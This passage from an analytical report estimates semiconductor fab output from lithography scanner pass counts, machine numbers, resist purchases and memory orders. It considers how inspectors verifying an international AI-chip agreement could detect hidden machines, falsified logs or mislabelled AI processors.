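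Actual counts, such as those from Maas and colleagues, are available mainly for older machines. The table shows these counts and other figures converted to a 30-day month. The other figures include an older SemiAnalysis estimate that ten machines could support about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, and a rule that ASML published in 2018, as quoted by Live in the Future.

| Basis | EUV passes per machine per month | Wafers from six machines at 20 passes each |
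|---|---|---|
| Invented fab, factor of 0.6 | 99,400 | 29,800 |
| Best week of one machine in 2022 (Maas and colleagues) | 87,000 | 26,100 |
| Patel, 2026 | 48,600 | 14,600 |
| ASML's 2018 rule (Live in the Future) | 45,000 | 13,500 |
| Half a million wafers a year (Maas and colleagues) | 41,700 | 12,500 |
| Older estimate for ten machines (SemiAnalysis) | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Fleet average, year to March 2023 | 27,000 | 8,100 |
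| SK Hynix order (Chen) | 25,000 | 7,500 |

The invented fab's machines make passes at a higher rate than any published figure. Those figures don't rule out this rate, because the record week came from a machine specified at only 160 wafers an hour, which achieved 76 percent of its specification. If a machine specified at 230 wafers an hour also achieved 76 percent, it would make about 125,000 passes a month, and six such machines would be enough for 37,500 wafers a month.

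An inspectorate that knew only the number of machines could accuse the same fab of hiding capacity or of exaggerating it, depending on which figure it used. With a factor of 0.6, the fab has two more machines than it needs to process 20,000 wafers, which would suggest hidden capacity. At Patel's rate it would need more than eight machines, so the declaration would look too high.

The factor also changes over time and from one owner to another. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* cites TSMC data in which daily output per EUV machine doubled between 2019 and 2023. In the same data, the number of machines grew tenfold and the number of EUV wafers grew 30-fold, which would mean that output per machine tripled. Either way, an inspectorate that used a factor from 2019 would have badly underestimated TSMC's output in 2023.

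### Counting passes instead of machines

If the errors in the inputs are independent of one another, the relative error in the result is approximately:

δW/W ≈ √[(δr/r)² + (δu/u)² + (δp/p)²]

Suppose the inspectorate knows the throughput to within 5 percent and the passes per wafer to within 10 percent, and believes that the factor is between 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.6 give or take 33 percent. The combined error is about 35 percent, nearly all of it from the factor. For the six machines, that is about 10,400 wafers a month, more than the 9,800 by which the estimated capacity exceeds the declared capacity. The apparent excess could therefore be an error in the estimate.

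With a measured count of passes, inspectors no longer need the throughput or the factor for the calculation. Suppose the scanners' logs record 420,000 EUV passes in a month, and the fab's records show that between 3 and 8 percent were tests or repeated exposures. That leaves between 386,000 and 407,000 production passes. If inspectors have followed a few lots and confirmed 20 passes per wafer, the fab processed between 19,300 and 20,400 wafers, an error of about 3 percent either way. If they knew only that the process needed between 15 and 25 passes, the range would widen to between 15,500 and 27,200 wafers, so following the lots is nearly as important as obtaining the count.

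A measured count shows only what the fab produced, but the logs can also give a minimum for its capacity. If the six machines made 125,000 passes in their best week of the year, the fab can make at least 536,000 passes in a 30-day month, enough for about 26,800 wafers. Its true capacity may be higher, because it may never have had enough orders to run every machine at full speed.

Records of machine hours are an intermediate form of evidence. ASML's figures for availability and utilisation would give the inspectorate two of the three parts of the factor, leaving only the loss of speed to estimate. If the fab keeps its doses secret, the uncertainty would still be large, but much smaller than if the inspectorate had only the list of machines.

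### From wafers to AI processors

The apparent spare capacity of 9,800 wafers a month comes to about 118,000 a year. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity built on Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 on a 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. The two extra EUV machines could therefore allow a fab to make the 3-nanometre chips for about two gigawatts of data centres each year. At Patel's estimate of roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost about $100 billion.

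To convert wafers into processors, we need the number of dies per wafer and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if nothing were wasted. Because the wafer is round, only about 65 fit. Fabs keep their yields secret, so we have to assume a range. If 50 to 80 percent of the dies work, 9,800 wafers a month contain between 320,000 and 510,000 working dies, enough for 160,000 to 255,000 processors if each uses two dies.

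These figures assume that every extra wafer carries AI processors, so they are upper limits. A data centre also needs other chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Nvidia's new central processor and its network switches use the same 3-nanometre family of processes as the latest AI chips from Google and Amazon. Patel's 55,000 wafers presumably include many of these supporting chips, so multiplying his figure by 65 dies would overstate the number of AI processors.

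A yield of 65 percent, give or take 15 points, adds an error of 23 percent. If the inspectorate estimates wafers from the number of machines, the error in the number of working dies grows from 35 to about 42 percent. If it measures the passes, the error is about 23 percent, almost entirely from the yield. More lithography data would then hardly improve the estimate, and inspectors would do better to ask for the fab's test results.

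### A fab without EUV

The same formula works for immersion DUV scanners, but the number of passes per wafer varies much more. Tom's Hardware gives 330 wafers an hour for ASML's current best immersion machines, compared with 275 for an older model. A fab with 20 of the older machines and a factor of 0.6 could make about 2.4 million immersion passes a month. That would be enough for about 240,000 wafers if it made only 28-nanometre chips, with ten immersion passes per wafer, or about 60,000 if it made only 7-nanometre chips by multiple patterning, with 40.

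Most such fabs make a mixture, and the number of machines reveals nothing about the proportions. If inspectors have both the passes and the wafer starts, they can estimate the mixture from the average. Say the fab starts 100,000 wafers and its logs record 2.4 million passes, or an average of 24 per wafer. If s is the share of 7-nanometre wafers, then:

10 × (1 − s) + 40 × s = 24

Advanced wafers make up about 47 percent of the total, or 47,000 wafers, but this result is sensitive to the number of passes assumed for the advanced process. The fab is making 56,000 advanced wafers if the process needs 35 passes, and 40,000 if it needs 45. If the fab also made a third product, the equation could not be solved without more data, such as the recipe codes for each lot.

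Chinese-made scanners would widen the range further. Tom's Hardware reports that the new Chinese immersion machine can reach 7 nanometres through multiple patterning, but that no throughput figures are available. An inspectorate would have to time the machine or read its logs before using the formula.

### An undeclared machine

So far the invented fab has given inspectors a complete list of machines and accurate logs. If it hid a seventh EUV machine, it could process about 5,000 more wafers a month, and the logs of the six declared machines would not record the extra EUV passes.

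But those wafers also need DUV passes. Patel says a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 masks, 20 of them for EUV, which leaves about 50 DUV passes. If the fab really processes 25,000 wafers a month, its DUV scanners make 1.25 million passes instead of the million that 20,000 wafers would need. An inspector who compared the DUV and EUV totals would notice that a fifth of the wafers seemed to be missing their EUV layers. To avoid this, the fab would also have to hide about two fast DUV scanners and the equipment that coats and develops the wafers.

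The best evidence from outside ASML would come from inspectors comparing the serial numbers of the machines on site with the declaration. They could use customs and payment records to decide where to look. Tom's Hardware puts the price of an NXE:3800E at about $180 million, while Patel gives $300 million to $400 million for an EUV machine, and a payment of either size would be hard to miss. Wasil and colleagues propose monitoring large transactions for AI hardware, but warn that buyers can use shell companies. They also describe Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check the buyers of defence goods before and after shipment. Similar checks on scanners would be most useful for second-hand DUV machines, since ASML already follows its EUV machines closely.

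### A disconnected machine

When a declared machine stops sending data, the inspectorate can still calculate the most work it could have done. In two weeks, one of the invented fab's machines could make about 46,000 passes at its normal rate, enough for 2,300 wafers. If the agreement allows an error of that size, the inspectorate can wait until the next visit and read the machine's log. If several machines disconnect, or one stays offline for months, the inspectorate needs other evidence sooner.

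An inspector could meter the machine's electricity to see whether it was switched on, although a machine without wafers still needs power for its pumps and cooling. Estimating the number of wafer passes from electricity is harder because the machines are becoming more efficient. ASML reports that energy use per wafer pass fell by 57 percent between 2018 and 2025, and ASML (2024) expected a reduction of 80 percent over 15 years. With the same amount of electricity, a machine at the 2025 level could expose 2.3 times as many wafers as one from 2018, so an inspector who used the 2018 figure would miss more than half of them.

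Chemical purchases are more closely related to the number of passes. The fab has to coat a wafer with fresh photoresist before each pass, and EUV layers need resists made for EUV light. If one of six equally busy machines really stood idle for three months, and the others didn't take over its work, the fab should use about a sixth less EUV resist in those months. The resist suppliers' delivery records would show this with some delay, unless the fab had built up a stock.

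### Altered logs

A fab could keep all its machines connected and falsify their logs. If it processed 25,000 wafers a month and removed every fifth wafer from its EUV and DUV logs, the totals and the ratio of EUV to DUV passes would both be consistent with a declared 20,000. The log's own protections, such as serial numbers and hashes, may not help if someone has changed the scanner's software.

The fab would still have to buy 25,000 blank wafers and enough photoresist for every pass. It could falsify its purchase records, but its suppliers would have their own records of the sales. The deliveries also provide a separate check on the process. If the fab receives enough EUV resist for 500,000 coatings and enough blank wafers for 25,000 starts, it is making about 20 EUV passes per wafer. Both figures need adjustment for waste, test wafers and changes in stock, so small discrepancies would not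 prove anything.

Altering logs every day for years would also require the help, or at least the silence, of several employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. They note that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

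Small falsifications would probably succeed. If the inspectorate can measure output only to within 3 percent, the fab could hide about 600 wafers a month, or 7,200 a year. By Patel's figures, that is enough 3-nanometre silicon for about 130 megawatts of data centres. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether to accept that amount at each fab, because no improvement in the formula would remove it.

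### A different product on the declared wafers

The formula cannot detect false labels, because they leave every wafer count unchanged. Suppose the fab declares that 5,000 of its 20,000 wafers carry AI processors and the rest phone processors, when 15,000 carry AI processors. The false declaration would be plausible, because Patel says that phone chips, mainly for Apple, used most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in the year before his interview. He also says that AI chips were taking over much of that capacity.

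Memory provides a better check. Patel's figures imply about three memory wafers for every 3-nanometre wafer in a Rubin data centre. The 10,000 mislabelled wafers would need about 31,000 memory wafers a month, or nearly 2 percent of the 1.7 million that ASML expected the whole industry to start each month in 2025. A memory maker's sales records could reveal such a large order even if the foundry's records were false. But the ratio would be different for another AI chip, and the check might not work for one that didn't use high-bandwidth memory.

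Inspectors could also look for the finished processors. A teardown of one AI processor sold as a phone chip would prove that its label was false, but would not show how many others had been mislabelled. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the fab to the data centre, which would let inspectors compare the number of chips in use with the number declared. If data centres contained more AI processors than all the fabs had declared, at least one declaration would be false.

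This comparison takes time, and a fab could delay it by storing the dies, since a month's worth of unpackaged dies takes up little space. A state preparing to leave an agreement could stockpile dies under a false label and package them later, so inspectors would have to check wafer lots before they left the fab.

### Yield, memory and packaging

Even a perfect count of exposure passes does not measure yield. An inspectorate could measure it by comparing the number of wafers that enter the testing area with the number of good dies that leave for packaging, if the fab agreed to disclose both.

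High-bandwidth memory is made in different fabs from logic chips. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 2 million EUV passes, 1.1 million of them for the 3-nanometre wafers. Memory accounts for most of the rest. At Dassen's average of five EUV exposures per memory wafer, 170,000 wafers need 850,000 passes. An inspectorate that monitored only logic fabs would therefore miss more than two fifths of the EUV work behind these data centres.

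Scanner logs would help in a memory fab, but they would not show how much of the output went to AI. ASML expected AI servers to need about a million memory wafers a month by 2030, out of 2.5 million in total, and these include ordinary memory as well as the stacked kind. The number of stacks per processor is also rising. Nvidia's Hopper chips have up to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Blackwell chips have eight, while a version of Rubin planned for 2027 has 12. With the same supply of stacks, Nvidia could make only half as many processors with 12 stacks as with six.

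The processor and its memory then have to be joined in a package, and this step can limit output even when there are plenty of wafers. Patel says TSMC's advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, was the main bottleneck for AI computing a couple of years ago, and that electric power and then the chips themselves later took its place. He expects ASML's EUV machines to become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. If he is right, the number of machines will become a better guide to output, because owners will have a strong incentive to run them as much as possible and the effective-use factor will vary less.

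In 2025 ASML shipped its first scanner designed for advanced packaging, the XT:260, which prints larger and coarser patterns than the machines in a fab. If packaging plants adopt it widely, their service reports and parts orders will also give ASML some evidence of how busy those plants are.
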